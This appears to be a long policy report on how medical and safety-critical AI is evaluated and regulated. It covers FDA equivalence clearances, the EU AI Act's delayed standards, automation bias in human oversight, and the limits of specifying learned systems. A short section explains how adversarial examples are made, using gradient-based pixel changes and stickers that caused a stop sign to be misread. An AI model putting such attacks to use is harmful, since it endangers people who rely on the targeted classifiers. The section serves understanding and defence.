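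Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports that screening detected 29% more cancers in the AI group and that radiologists had 44% less reading to do. ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* reports that the rate of false positives was no higher. Extra detections are not necessarily a benefit, because some tumours would never have caused harm. The researchers therefore also counted interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a normal screening result and before the next round. These should be less common if the program finds dangerous tumours earlier, and more common if it leads the single reader to overlook tumours.

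*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers and colleagues, 2026) compares interval cancer rates in the trial's final results. HealthDay's *AI-Supported Mammography Screening Noninferior to Double Reading for Interval Cancer Rate* (2026) gives them as 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. The trial does not establish that AI lowered the rate, although AusDoc and ecancer both reported the 12% difference as a reduction. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio between the two rates runs from 0.65 to 1.18, so the data are compatible with a large fall or a modest rise. The researchers designed the trial to show that AI-supported reading was not worse by more than 20%, and it narrowly did. Together with the extra cancers found and the work saved, that is good evidence for using the program in Swedish screening.

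The result may not hold in other settings. American clinics normally use one reader, so they have no second reading to save, and a different AI system might perform differently on the same women. The trial also didn't measure deaths from breast cancer. It had unusual advantages, because Sweden invites a whole population to be screened, reads the images under a common procedure and can follow up the women afterwards. Even with these advantages, it took more than four years to get from the start of recruitment in 2021 to the final results in January 2026.

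### What authorised devices have shown

Few authorised devices have evidence of this kind. The FDA's public list of AI-enabled devices had 1,614 entries after its update of 4 September 2026, according to IntuitionLabs' *FDA-Approved AI Medical Devices List* (2026). The most detailed recent analysis covers the 1,430 devices authorised by the end of 2025. AuntMinnie's *Radiology dominates thirty years of FDA AI device approvals* reports that 1,376 of these (96%) came through the 510(k) route. The other 54 came through the De Novo and premarket approval routes. GigHz's *Three in Four FDA Authorizations of AI Medical Devices Were in Radiology* (2026), a release from the company whose founder led the analysis, reports that 331 devices were authorised in 2025 alone. It also cautions that the list is incomplete and that a count of authorisations does not measure benefit to patients.

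Windecker and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use*, reviewed the FDA's public summaries of 903 devices. The summaries reported a clinical performance study for 56% of the devices and stated that the maker had done none for another 24%. Only twelve devices had a randomised study. Fewer than a third of the devices with a clinical study had results broken down by sex, and fewer than a quarter by age group. Without these breakdowns, a hospital cannot tell whether a device that performs well on average performs poorly for the patients it mostly treats.

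Public summaries may leave out studies that the agency saw, so these numbers probably understate what makers submitted. But hospitals have only the summaries. Omission is also a less likely explanation when a summary explicitly states that no clinical study took place, though some of these devices may not have needed one. For example, a maker can check software that measures organ volume against manual measurements.

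Recalls give some evidence of how devices perform after authorisation. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee et al., 2025) examined 950 devices and found 182 recalls affecting 60 of them. The most common cause was an error in diagnosis or measurement. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation, and devices without reported clinical validation were more likely to be recalled. This association does not prove that a clinical study would have prevented the faults. Publicly traded companies accounted for about half of the devices but more than 90% of the recalls, which may reflect commercial pressure, or more hospitals may use these companies' products and notice their faults. A recall can also mean a software correction rather than a withdrawal. The early timing is still a concern, because a study before release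 would have had some chance of catching a fault that appears within months. Very rare faults are a separate statistical problem, because a study of realistic size is unlikely to detect them.

### Is the equivalence route a loophole?

Kim (2026), in *Rebooting FDA Regulation of Medical AI*, argues that the FDA made a category error when it extended its device rules to software in the 1980s, and another when it later extended them to machine learning. Congress wrote those rules in 1976 for physical objects. Kim considers substantial equivalence fundamentally incompatible with systems whose behaviour comes from statistical patterns in data. He also objects that the agency has been shifting safety assessment from before sale to after, despite its weak record of monitoring products on the market. His proposed remedies include regulating medical AI as a drug or creating a new FDA centre for it.

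The Institute of Medicine had already raised this complaint about medical devices in general in a 2011 report commissioned by the FDA. It recommended replacing the 510(k) route because similarity to an earlier device does not establish safety if the earlier device was never shown to be safe. Many chains of predicates lead back to products sold before 1976 that had never been reviewed for safety.

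Learned systems make the problem worse in two ways. A new program can have the same design and purpose as its predicate and still make different errors, because it was trained on different data. Small losses can also accumulate. Suppose each comparison can rule out only drops in sensitivity of more than two percentage points. After five generations, each cleared against the last, the newest device could be almost ten points less sensitive than the first, even though every comparison was favourable.

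The first argument for the route is that the regulation lets the required evidence vary with the device. Many AI devices do modest jobs, such as removing noise from a scan or moving an urgent case to the top of a radiologist's list, and a doctor still reads every image. Running a trial on the scale of MASAI for each of the 331 devices authorised in 2025 would be impractical, and the delay would keep useful tools from some patients. AuntMinnie's *FDA updates its list of AI, machine learning-enabled medical devices* quotes an FDA statement that listed devices have had "a focused review" of their overall safety and effectiveness, including whether the study population was diverse enough for the intended use. A De Novo decision can also raise the standard for later devices, because once the FDA has attached special controls to a type of device, each later maker has to meet them as well as show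 equivalence.

Equivalence decisions can still be sound, though Kim is right that resemblance is weak evidence for a learned system. A maker can run the new program and its predicate on the same representative cases and compare their errors. If the predicate has shown a clinical benefit, and the new program performs as well in the same population, a further trial may add little. The argument for equivalence is weakest when the predicate never had such evidence or the maker compared features instead of results. The public summaries often give too little detail for an outsider to tell which of these happened.

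### Devices built on generative models

These standards are harder to apply to generative models, which produce new text or images. A program that looks for pneumonia takes one kind of input and returns one number, so a developer can count its errors. A medical chatbot may receive any question and can answer the same question differently on different days. It may also produce "hallucinations", false statements that look credible.

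In November 2024, the FDA took this question to a new panel of outside advisers, the Digital Health Advisory Committee. According to the recap of the first day in FDA's *Total Product Lifecycle Considerations for Generative AI-Enabled Devices* (2024), the main concerns about testing before release included how to define the scope of a device's intended use, how to limit hallucinations and their effects, and how to obtain diverse data. Participants also discussed devices built on foundation models, which are large models trained for many purposes, often by another company. They wanted oversight in proportion to risk. The chair, the cardiologist Ami Bhatt, acknowledged that they had raised many questions about managing risk and found few answers. Troy Tazbaz, who directed the FDA's digital health centre, asked them to set priorities, including whether the agency needed different ways of evaluating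 these devices.

In August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper on this question that does not commit the agency to a policy. Mondaq's *A US Discussion Paper On How To Regulate Generative AI-enabled Medical Devices* (2026) describes the FDA paper's main proposal, which is to assess generative AI devices somewhat as medical boards assess doctors. A developer would first benchmark the device's clinical knowledge, safety behaviour and communication, then confirm the results under realistic conditions. Depending on the risk, this could mean using past patient data, running the device silently alongside normal care, having clinicians judge its answers, or conducting a prospective study. The risk would depend on how much the device does by itself and how badly a wrong output could hurt someone.

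The comparison with doctors has a weakness. An examination covers a small part of medicine, and medical boards rely on it because candidates have also spent years in supervised training and a person who can answer hard questions can usually answer easier ones. Neither can be assumed of a model, which may pass a difficult examination and then make an error that no student would. The confirmation stage therefore matters more for a device than for a doctor, but the paper does not specify how much confirmation a given device would need. The FDA is also considering whether to accept more uncertainty before release in exchange for closer monitoring afterwards, according to MedTech Dive. *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* (Reuter, 2026) reports that patients, providers and companies submitted hundreds of comments.

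Foundation models create a further difficulty because a device maker may know little about how another company trained the model inside its product. The discussion paper suggests that model developers could voluntarily file confidential information with the FDA, much as a gelatin capsule maker can disclose its ingredients to the agency without telling the drug company that uses the capsules. Applied Clinical Trials (2026) notes that such a file would not authorise the model for any use, and the device maker would still have to demonstrate safety and effectiveness independently.

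Sources disagree on whether the FDA has authorised a generative AI device. In June 2026 the company UpDoc announced that the FDA had cleared what UpDoc called the first medical software with language models that talk to patients. But a spokesperson for HHS, the FDA's parent department, later told MedTech Dive that the FDA had not yet authorised any generative AI device, and The Medical Futurist's *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices* (2026) reports the same.

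FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary* explains how both claims could be made. UpDoc helps adults with type 2 diabetes follow an insulin plan set by their clinician, and FDA found it equivalent to an earlier insulin program called d-Nav. The summary mentions a "Conversation Service" and input by voice or text, but no language model. Its entry for clinical studies reads only "Not applicable". The evidence consisted of usability studies with patients and clinicians, software documentation and testing. A plan for later changes requires the dosing logic to remain deterministic, so that the same inputs always give the same dose. *First FDA-Cleared AI Agent and LLM Enabled Device Confirmed* (2026), by the regulatory consultancy Innolitics, separates the conversation with the patient from the fixed protocol that sets the dose.

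Equivalence to d-Nav is a reasonable basis for trusting the software's calculation, but much weaker evidence that it handles the conversation with the patient correctly. If a patient reports a blood sugar of 115 and the software records 150, a correct formula will calculate the dose from the wrong number. The usability studies may have tested for such mistakes, but the summary gives no error rates.

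In September 2026 the FDA cleared chest X-ray software derived from a foundation model, according to *Foundation Model-Based Chest X-Ray AI Software Gets FDA Nod* (Hall, 2026). The software detects and locates abnormalities, a narrower task than writing text, so its maker can still measure sensitivity and specificity for each finding. Software that drafts whole radiology reports is harder to assess, because a draft can omit a finding, invent one or describe a real one misleadingly. The FDA has given several such products a breakthrough designation, including one announced in November 2026 in *Harrison.ai Receives FDA Breakthrough Device Designation* (2026). The designation gives a company closer contact with reviewers and prioritized review, but does not allow it to sell the product.

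A pilot programme called TEMPO exempts participating companies from needing authorisation before release while they collect data from real use, according to MedTech Dive. One participant, Limbic, offers cognitive behavioural therapy through telephone calls with an AI voice agent. Patients in the pilot are therefore using the product while Limbic gathers the evidence that approval would normally require first.

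## What would it mean to use a learned system under accepted standards?

Propofol, a common anaesthetic, can stop a patient's breathing within minutes. Under its US label, only people trained in anaesthetics should give it for general anaesthesia, since they can monitor the patient's oxygen level and ventilate the lungs until the drug wears off. No regulator would approve it as a sleeping aid to take at home. The criterion of use under accepted standards likewise ties the approval of other products to who will use them and with what safeguards.

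This reasoning assumes that the supervisor can notice a failure and correct it in time. An anaesthetist can, because a falling oxygen level sets off an alarm. Someone supervising a learned system often has no such signal, because a wrong diagnosis looks much like a right one. The criterion therefore depends on both the rules for using a system and how well people catch its errors.

### Technical, professional and operating rules

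Technical standards tell a maker how to build and check a product, and some are precise. *AI and Product Safety Standards Under the EU AI Act* (Pouget and Zuhdi, 2024) describes the European specification for tests that diagnose infections such as HIV. It sets the number of experiments, whether experts or laypeople should run them, what to record and the scores a test must exceed, so two assessors with the same data should reach the same verdict. Standards for AI are much vaguer, partly because engineers usually verify software by checking its components one at a time, which they cannot do with a learned system. IEC 61508, an international safety standard for electronic systems, recommends against using AI in safety-critical roles for this reason. Aviation's software standards depend on similar component checks.

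Professional standards of care develop slowly from practice, so they can discourage the use of a good system. Price, Gerke and Cohen (2019), in *Potential Liability for Physicians Using Artificial Intelligence*, pointed out that a doctor who gives customary care is usually safe from liability even if an AI program correctly recommended something else, while a doctor who follows an unusual recommendation and harms the patient is not. Doctors are therefore legally safest if they use the program only to confirm what they would have done anyway, which gives up much of its possible benefit. This could change once consulting such programs becomes customary.

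Conditions of use limit where and how people may operate a product. They include its intended use, the human oversight it needs and its operating domain, meaning the roads, weather or patient groups it is approved for. For example, the United Nations rules for automated lane keeping, adopted in 2020, let a car steer and brake by itself only at speeds up to 60 km/h, on roads that are closed to pedestrians and cyclists and have a physical barrier between the two directions of traffic.

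Such conditions protect people only if users follow them. *Machine Learning in the Wild* (Arshid, Bifolco and colleagues, 2026) examined 173 open-source projects in fields such as healthcare, finance and autonomous driving. In 45 of them, a model's output drove decisions, and 36 of those had no step in the code for a person to approve the result. The researchers judged that 25 of the 45 potentially breached the model's terms of use, some of which forbid automating high-stakes decisions without human review. Some of these projects may be experiments that nobody relies on, and a person could supervise a system without any trace in its code. But the study shows how easily developers can build a product without following the model supplier's conditions.

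### How the EU AI Act classifies and assesses systems

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 is an ambitious attempt to make such standards a condition of sale. Its main duties apply to "high-risk" systems, of which there are two kinds. Mondaq's *EU Publishes Draft Guidelines On Classification Of High-Risk AI Systems* describes the first as products already under European safety law, such as medical devices and lifts, and their safety components, but only if that law requires an outside assessment of the product. The second is systems used in eight areas, which the National Law Review's *What to Know About the European Commission's Draft Guidelines* lists as biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democratic processes.

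In those eight areas, classification depends on the purpose that the provider (usually the developer) states for the system. Mondaq's *EU AI Act* reports that, under the European Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026, having a human reviewer does not take a system out of the high-risk category, because the reviewer doesn't change the system's purpose. Providers also cannot avoid the category by splitting one system into several harmless-looking parts. They can claim an exemption if they judge that the system poses no significant risk of harm. They make this judgement before any authority looks at it, but they must document their reasons and register the system.

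A provider of a high-risk system must manage risks, control the quality of its data, keep technical documentation, build in automatic logging, inform users and make human oversight possible. The system must be accurate, robust and secure enough for its purpose. The provider also needs a quality management system, meaning written procedures and responsibilities for developing the product and monitoring it after sale.

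Before a system goes on sale, it must undergo a conformity assessment, which checks that it meets these requirements. In seven of the eight areas, the provider does the assessment itself. Under the text reproduced in the European Commission's *Article 43*, the provider follows a procedure called internal control, in which it checks its own documentation and quality management system and then declares that the system complies. Authorities can later demand changes or order a withdrawal, but nobody outside the company has to approve the system before it is sold. This self-certification applies to software that ranks job applicants or assesses claims for welfare benefits.

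According to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 43 Conformity Assessment*, a provider of a biometric system, such as facial recognition, may choose between internal control and assessment by a notified body if it has applied the relevant European standards. A notified body is an independent organisation that a national authority designates to assess products. A provider that has applied neither those standards nor equivalent specifications from the Commission must use a notified body. For products such as medical devices, the provider follows the procedure that product law already requires, with the AI requirements added. If that procedure allows self-assessment for makers who apply the relevant standards, they may use this option only if they have also applied standards or Commission specifications covering all the AI requirements.

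Finished standards can therefore reduce outside scrutiny as well as clarify the rules. They also carry a legal advantage called the presumption of conformity. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that a system built to a harmonised standard, meaning one written at the Commission's request and cited in the EU's Official Journal, is presumed to satisfy the requirements that the standard covers. Public authorities then have to prove that the system does not comply. The Commission reviews each standard before citing it. Since 1985, lawmakers have set the essential requirements in European product law, and standards bodies have worked out the details.

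### The missing standards

European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, reports that the Commission asked the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC in May 2023 to deliver standards for the Act by April 2025. They missed that deadline and a second one in August 2025. The request covers ten areas, including data quality, human oversight, accuracy and robustness. By October 2026 the two bodies had completed one harmonised standard, EN 18286, on quality management. Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* dates the standard's entry into force to 14 October.

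CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) claims that the standard "changes everything." EN 18286 gives providers a framework for governance, documentation and control over a system's life cycle, and so a clearer way to meet one article of the Act. But it is a quality management standard, so it covers how a company works and not, like the HIV specification, what the product can do. A company could follow every procedure, record its tests carefully and still sell a program that misses too many cancers. The standards on accuracy and robustness, which are still in development, will have to address that.

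Lawmakers responded by postponing the duties. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved the start date for systems in the eight areas from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and for AI in regulated products from August 2027 to 2 August 2028. It cites the late standards and the slow creation of national authorities. It also clarifies an exemption for older systems. If a provider lawfully sells one unit of a model before the start date that applies, it may keep selling identical units afterwards without meeting the new requirements, unless it significantly changes the design. This gives companies a reason to release systems before the deadline.

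Part of the delay may come from asking engineers to settle questions outside engineering. The Act covers harm to fundamental rights as well as to health and safety. Pouget and Zuhdi reported in 2024 that the standards writers were reluctant to set acceptable levels of risk to rights because they felt they lacked both the expertise and the authority. Consumer and civil rights groups agreed that such decisions belonged in the democratic process. If a hiring program scores women 20% lower than men on average, a standard can specify how to measure that gap, but somebody has to decide whether a gap of that size should block the sale.

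It therefore also matters who writes the standards. The joint committee of CEN and CENELEC includes experts from industry, academia and civil society, while Commission officials observe but do not draft. In its November 2026 announcement *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, the European Ombudsman, the EU's watchdog on maladministration, called for more openness. If a private committee in effect decides how many errors are acceptable, the public has a strong claim to know how it reached that number. National authorities have begun to issue their own advice, such as the *Human oversight guideline* from Spain's AI agency, AESIA, and this advice may differ from the eventual European standard.

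### Can standards come before experience?

People come to accept a standard after they have used products built to it and seen how often they fail. No one has that experience with a new kind of system, and a law that permits use only under accepted standards would stop anyone from gaining it. The DEA's old requirement that a Schedule I drug be generally available had the same defect.

The AI Act avoids the strictest form of this circularity. Harmonised standards are voluntary, so a provider can prove in other ways that its system meets the requirements. Providers can also gather evidence before sale in regulatory sandboxes, test programmes supervised by an authority. Every member state must have at least one available by August 2027. Outside the sandboxes, the European Union now also allows testing under real conditions for high-risk AI in products such as medical devices.

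These routes provide some experience, but probably not enough. Supervised tests are small and participants know they are being watched, so the tests can miss rare failures and careless habits that appear over years of ordinary use. Many systems in the eight areas are already in ordinary use in Europe and will remain so during the postponement, so standards writers could in principle learn from them. But automatic logging is among the postponed duties, so providers and users may learn a great deal in the next year without keeping the records others would need to learn from it.

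The usual reply is that the first standards can be provisional. Authorities approve a narrow use under cautious rules, watch what happens and revise the rules. This is a good reply, and standards bodies already publish technical specifications when too much is uncertain for a full standard. The lane-keeping rules also started this way, with the 60 km/h limit. In June 2022 governments voted to raise the limit to 130 km/h and permit automated lane changes, but they had little experience to go on. Honda had leased about a hundred cars with such a system in Japan, and Mercedes had begun selling its version in Germany only the month before. Revising a standard corrects it only if authorities are responding to evidence from use, and commercial pressure can lead them to revise it before they have that evidence.

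A second difficulty is the legal effect of a provisional standard. If it carries the full presumption of conformity, authorities must prove that a system breaks the law even though nobody yet knows whether the standard is adequate. The Act partly addresses this for biometric systems by letting the Commission cite a standard with a restriction, in which case a notified body must assess the restricted part. Extending this to other high-risk systems would let the Commission use a new standard without treating it as proven. It would also require many more qualified assessors, and their slow appointment was one reason for the postponement.

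### Do supervisors catch the errors?

Article 14 of the Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. According to the text published by Mishcon de Reya, supervisors must be able to understand the system's limits, detect unexpected performance, disregard or override the output, and remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. The rule relies partly on awareness to counter this bias, but several experiments suggest that awareness is not enough.

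In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch et al., 2023), 27 radiologists graded mammograms on a standard scale for the likelihood of cancer. Each mammogram came with a suggested grade that the researchers had chosen but presented as an AI program's. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the program. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong. The least experienced radiologists graded about 80% of cases correctly when the suggestion was right and about 20% when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists fell from 82% to 46%.

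As in any reader study, no patient's care was at stake. The program was also wrong far more often than a good product would be. That should have made its errors easier to notice, since people tend to become less alert when failures are rare. But assigning an exact grade is harder than deciding whether to call a patient back, so the figures do not directly show how many cancers would be missed.

Language models raise the same concern. They give reasons as well as an answer, and a fluent reason can make a wrong answer more persuasive. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., 2025) reports a randomised trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan, all of whom had completed 20 hours of AI training that included how to evaluate a model's output critically. Each doctor worked through six written cases and could consult diagnostic advice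 from ChatGPT. One group received advice free of errors, while the other received advice into which the researchers had inserted errors for three of the six cases. Diagnostic scores averaged 85% in the first group and 73% in the second.

The trial was small, used written cases and had no untrained group, so it cannot show whether the training helped. It does show that a considerable effect remained after 20 hours of training. That is awkward for a law that relies on awareness, especially since the EU has weakened its general training duty. Companies once had to ensure that their staff had a sufficient level of AI literacy, but under the 2026 amendments they need only take measures to support it, without guaranteeing any specific level. They must still assign oversight of high-risk systems to competent, trained people, but this separate duty is among those postponed.

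Supervisors may also lose the skill that makes them useful. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń et al., 2025) studied experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced a program to highlight growths in the bowel. It compared colonoscopies done without the program in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. The doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of 795 patients before and 22.4% of 648 patients after.

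The comparison was not randomised, so the patients or the workload may have changed between the two periods, and three months is a short time to lose a skill in. If the effect is real, it directly weakens the case for supervision, because a hospital might approve a program on the grounds that its doctors can correct it, then find that using the program has made them worse at doing so. Airlines face a similar problem with autopilots and use simulators to keep pilots in practice.

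### When supervision reduces error

A supervisor can do harm by overruling a system that is right. Suppose a program errs in a share e of cases. The supervisor corrects a share c of its errors, and wrongly overrules it in a share w of the cases it got right. The error rate of the two together is:

combined error = e(1 − c) + (1 − e)w

If a supervisor corrects half of a program's errors but wrongly overrules 2% of its correct answers, supervision lowers a 5% error rate to 4.4% but raises a 1% error rate to about 2.5%. Better programs therefore need better supervisors, or supervisors who intervene less. Equal error rates may not be equally serious, though. A hospital might accept several unnecessary biopsies to avoid one missed cancer.

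The wider evidence fits this pattern. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments and found that people working with AI did worse on average than the better of the two alone. The combination tended to beat the better of the two when the people were better than the AI at the task, and to fall short of it when the AI was better. In many of the experiments the participants were not professionals, so the average is a weak guide to any one hospital. But the result counts against the assumption that adding a person always makes a system safer.

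A radiologist who sees the program's answer first is no longer an independent check on it, because that answer can influence their own. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested designs that made people think before accepting an AI's advice, for example by having them decide before they saw it. These designs reduced reliance on wrong advice more than explanations from the AI did. But participants liked them least, so a busy clinic may switch them off unless the conditions of approval forbid it.

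German breast screening is a large-scale example. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann et al., 2025) covers 463,094 women, some of whose mammograms were read with the help of an AI program. After a radiologist judged a mammogram normal, the program issued an alert if it had rated the mammogram highly suspicious, and the radiologist could look again. These alerts led to 204 cancer diagnoses. Overall, radiologists who used the program found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women, against 5.7 without it, and did not call more women back. Radiologists chose when to use the program, so the groups may have differed in ways that the researchers' adjustments missed. Still, the arrangement is sensible because the radiologist and the program can each catch the other's errors.

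This depends on the workplace as much as on the product. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, argue that the Act's focus on providers does not adequately address design and context as causes of automation bias. A provider can add a warning to the screen, but the hospital decides how much time a radiologist has for each scan and whether disagreeing with the program means filling in a form.

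A regulator that counts human oversight as a safeguard should therefore ask for measurements of how well it works, as it would for a mechanical safeguard. The developer could test typical users under a realistic workload, include cases where the system is wrong, and report how many of those errors the users corrected and how many right answers they overruled. Hospitals could repeat the test after approval. Airport security already does something similar, using software that inserts images of fake weapons into X-rays of real luggage and tells screeners afterwards whether they spotted the weapons.

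## Why can a learned system's behaviour not be fully specified in advance?

Supervisors have less to catch when engineers can check before release that a system does what it should. That check requires a specification, which states what the system must do for every input it may receive. In aviation, DO-178C, a standard the US body RTCA published in 2011, describes a strict process for developing software from a specification. American and European authorities accept it as a way to show that aircraft software meets their rules.

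### From requirement to code and back

*Deep Reinforcement Learning Based Systems for Safety Critical Applications in Aerospace* (2024) describes how engineers derive high-level software requirements from the requirements for a whole aircraft system, then break them down into low-level requirements. For example, a high-level requirement might be to warn the pilots when the aircraft is below 500 feet with its landing gear up. The low-level requirements specify which height sensor to read, how often to read it and what sound to play. A programmer then writes a few lines of code that compare the height with 500 feet, check the gear and sound a horn.

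The engineers must record which code carries out each requirement and which tests check it, and they must link each piece of code back to a requirement. The tests come from the requirements, so for the horn they would include 499 feet and 501 feet, with the gear up and with it down. A tool then measures structural coverage, the share of the program that ran during the tests. If the tests never reached a line that silences the horn at high speed, the engineers have to find out whether the testers overlooked a requirement, nobody wrote the requirement down, or the line doesn't belong in the program. For the most critical software, the tests must also show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself.

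*Bounding the Black Box* (2026) reports that no recorded crash of a commercial aircraft has been attributed to a failure in software certified under the standard. But tracing only protects against code that departs from its specification, so the specification itself can still be wrong. Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, after flight-control software did what its requirements called for and repeatedly pushed their noses down because of a false reading from a single sensor.

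### Where the method breaks down

A neural network that detects pedestrians in a car's camera images runs on a short program that mostly multiplies, adds and replaces negative numbers with zero. Nearly the same code could run a network that reads chest X-rays. The network's behaviour comes from its parameters, so no line of code implements a requirement such as detecting pedestrians at night. No single parameter corresponds to a requirement either. *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026) quotes a report on neural networks in aviation that calls the link between requirements and implementation "statistical rather than deterministic".

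The same paper argues that neural networks also lack the repeatable behaviour that DO-178C assumes. This point is weaker, because a network with frozen parameters normally gives the same output for the same input, so an engineer can repeat a test exactly. Testing is difficult because nobody has written down the right output for most of the inputs the network will receive.

Structural coverage, the share of a program's code that tests run, is no help because a single photograph runs nearly every line, whatever the network has learned. *DeepXplore* (Pei et al., 2017) proposed measuring how many of the network's neurons, the small units that make it up, a set of tests activates. But *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* (Harel-Canada et al., 2020) found that increasing this number produced tests that detected fewer defects. A network's output depends on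 which neurons are active together, and no set of tests can cover all the combinations. With only 300 neurons, each either on or off, there could be up to 2³⁰⁰ patterns, or about 10⁹⁰.

Defining the requirement is an even harder problem. Engineers can check a network against the requirement "recognise a pedestrian" only if they have a definition that covers every image, including images of people in wheelchairs, children in carnival costumes and life-size figures on posters. In March 2018 an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that the car's software had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software classified her at different moments as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object, but never as a pedestrian, and its designers had not allowed for people crossing away from a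 crosswalk. The board also blamed the safety driver, who had been looking at a phone.

A committee could remove some ambiguity by deciding, for example, that a person pushing a bicycle counts as a pedestrian. But the committee would express its decisions in words, while the network receives a grid of numbers. Even for greyscale pictures of 100 by 100 pixels with 256 shades, the number of possible pictures has more than 24,000 digits. A complete specification would have to separate the pictures that show a pedestrian from those that do not. Anyone who could write such a rule could program it directly instead of training a network.

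### Training data as a partial specification

Developers supply examples instead of a rule. Each labelled image works as a very small requirement, because it gives the right output for one input. The numerical objective, the average penalty that training reduces, defines how serious each kind of error is. The examples and the objective together only partly specify the network's behaviour. A DO-178C requirement applies every time the software runs, but the average penalty can be low even if the network fails badly on a rare kind of image. The examples also leave open what the network should do with any image that differs from them.

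A simple case shows how much this leaves open. Let a measure how strongly an image shows a human shape, and let b measure how strongly it shows a pedestrian crossing. A very small network computes:

score = w₁a + w₂b

Suppose a network scores an image by multiplying a and b by a weight each and adding the results, where a is 1 if the image contains a human shape and 0 if it doesn't, and b is 1 if it contains a crossing and 0 if it doesn't. If every pedestrian in the training images is on a crossing, and every crossing has a pedestrian on it, then a and b are always equal, so any two weights that add up to 1 give the same scores on these images. A network with weights of 1 and 0 relies entirely on the human shape, while one with weights of 0 and 1 relies entirely on the crossing. Both networks give the same scores in tests on similar images. But when someone steps into the road where there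 is no crossing, a is 1 and b is 0, so the first network gives a score of 1 and the second gives 0.

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified if it could produce many models that do equally well on the usual test data. To test for this, they trained 50 copies of a standard image classifier on the same images, changing only the random seed, a number that fixes chance elements of training such as the starting values of the parameters. The copies averaged 75.9% correct on ordinary test images, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points, and 19.7% on heavily pixelated versions, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. The researchers found no clear sign that a copy's score on the ordinary images predicted its score on the pixelated ones.

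The pixelated images are an extreme case, since nobody would approve a classifier that is right 20% of the time. A medical example in the same study is closer to a real approval. The researchers trained ten versions of a program that detects diabetic eye disease, again differing only in their random starting values, and tested them on images from a type of camera absent from the training data. Accuracy varied more between the versions on these images than on the standard test set. Only 287 images came from the new camera, so the size of the effect is uncertain. The variation still matters for approval, because a developer could retrain an approved product on the same data and get one that behaves differently in some clinics. A regulator therefore has to approve a particular set of parameters, not only the procedure that produced them.

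Larger models do not necessarily remove the problem. The same study included a much bigger classifier, which was more accurate and varied less on pixelated images, but varied more than the smaller one on low-contrast images. In *Diversify and Disambiguate*, Lee, Yao and Finn (2022) later tried to make use of the ambiguity. They trained several versions of a model to make the same predictions on labelled examples but different predictions on unlabelled ones from a new setting. A few extra labels then showed which version to keep. This lets developers add the missing part of the specification after the ambiguity has appeared. It works only if the unlabelled examples reveal the ambiguity, so someone must still collect suitable examples.

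### Adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly so that a network misclassifies it. Training adjusts a network's parameters to reduce its error. An attacker can keep the parameters fixed and use the same method to adjust an image's pixels so that the error increases. Each pixel may change too little for a person to notice, but the effects on the network's output add up. Attacks also work on physical objects. *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification* (Eykholt et al., 2018) reports that a classifier mistook a stop sign with black and white stickers on it for a speed limit sign in about 85% of the video frames filmed from a moving car.

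The training examples never stated that a few stickers should make no difference. Developers can add a requirement of this kind. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, define a network as locally robust at an input x if it gives the same answer for every input x′ that satisfies:

|xᵢ − x′ᵢ| ≤ δ for every i

Here xᵢ is one of the numbers that make up the input, such as the brightness of a pixel, and δ is the largest change allowed. This is an exact requirement that engineers can check, and training on altered images helps a network meet it. But it covers only small changes to one chosen input. The stickers changed a few pixels by a large amount, so a network could satisfy the requirement for a small δ and still misread the sign.

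### Learning assurance in aviation

Aviation regulators have responded by setting requirements for the data and the training as well as for the finished software. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) calls this learning assurance. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani and colleagues, 2026) describes EASA's process as W-shaped. Conventional development follows a V, down from the requirements to the code and back up through the tests, and EASA adds stages for training a model and verifying it.

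A company seeking approval for a runway detector, for instance, would first define the detector's operating domain, including the airports, weather, light and cameras. It would then have to show that its data represent this domain and that the model is stable and robust throughout it, even in rare and extreme conditions. It would also have to test the trained model against its requirements and put a limit on how much worse the model could perform on new data than on the data used to develop it.

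Learning assurance restores some traceability, because a reviewer can follow a requirement for night landings to the images that represent them and the tests that use those images. If there are no night images, the reviewer can find the gap before the system flies. But a dataset can satisfy every written requirement and still lack a condition that nobody thought to list. The limit on errors with new data is also hard to supply. Christensen and colleagues note that, according to EASA's guidance, the available mathematical bounds are usually too loose to be useful for large networks. For example, a bound might guarantee only that a detector will be wrong in no more than 90% of new cases.

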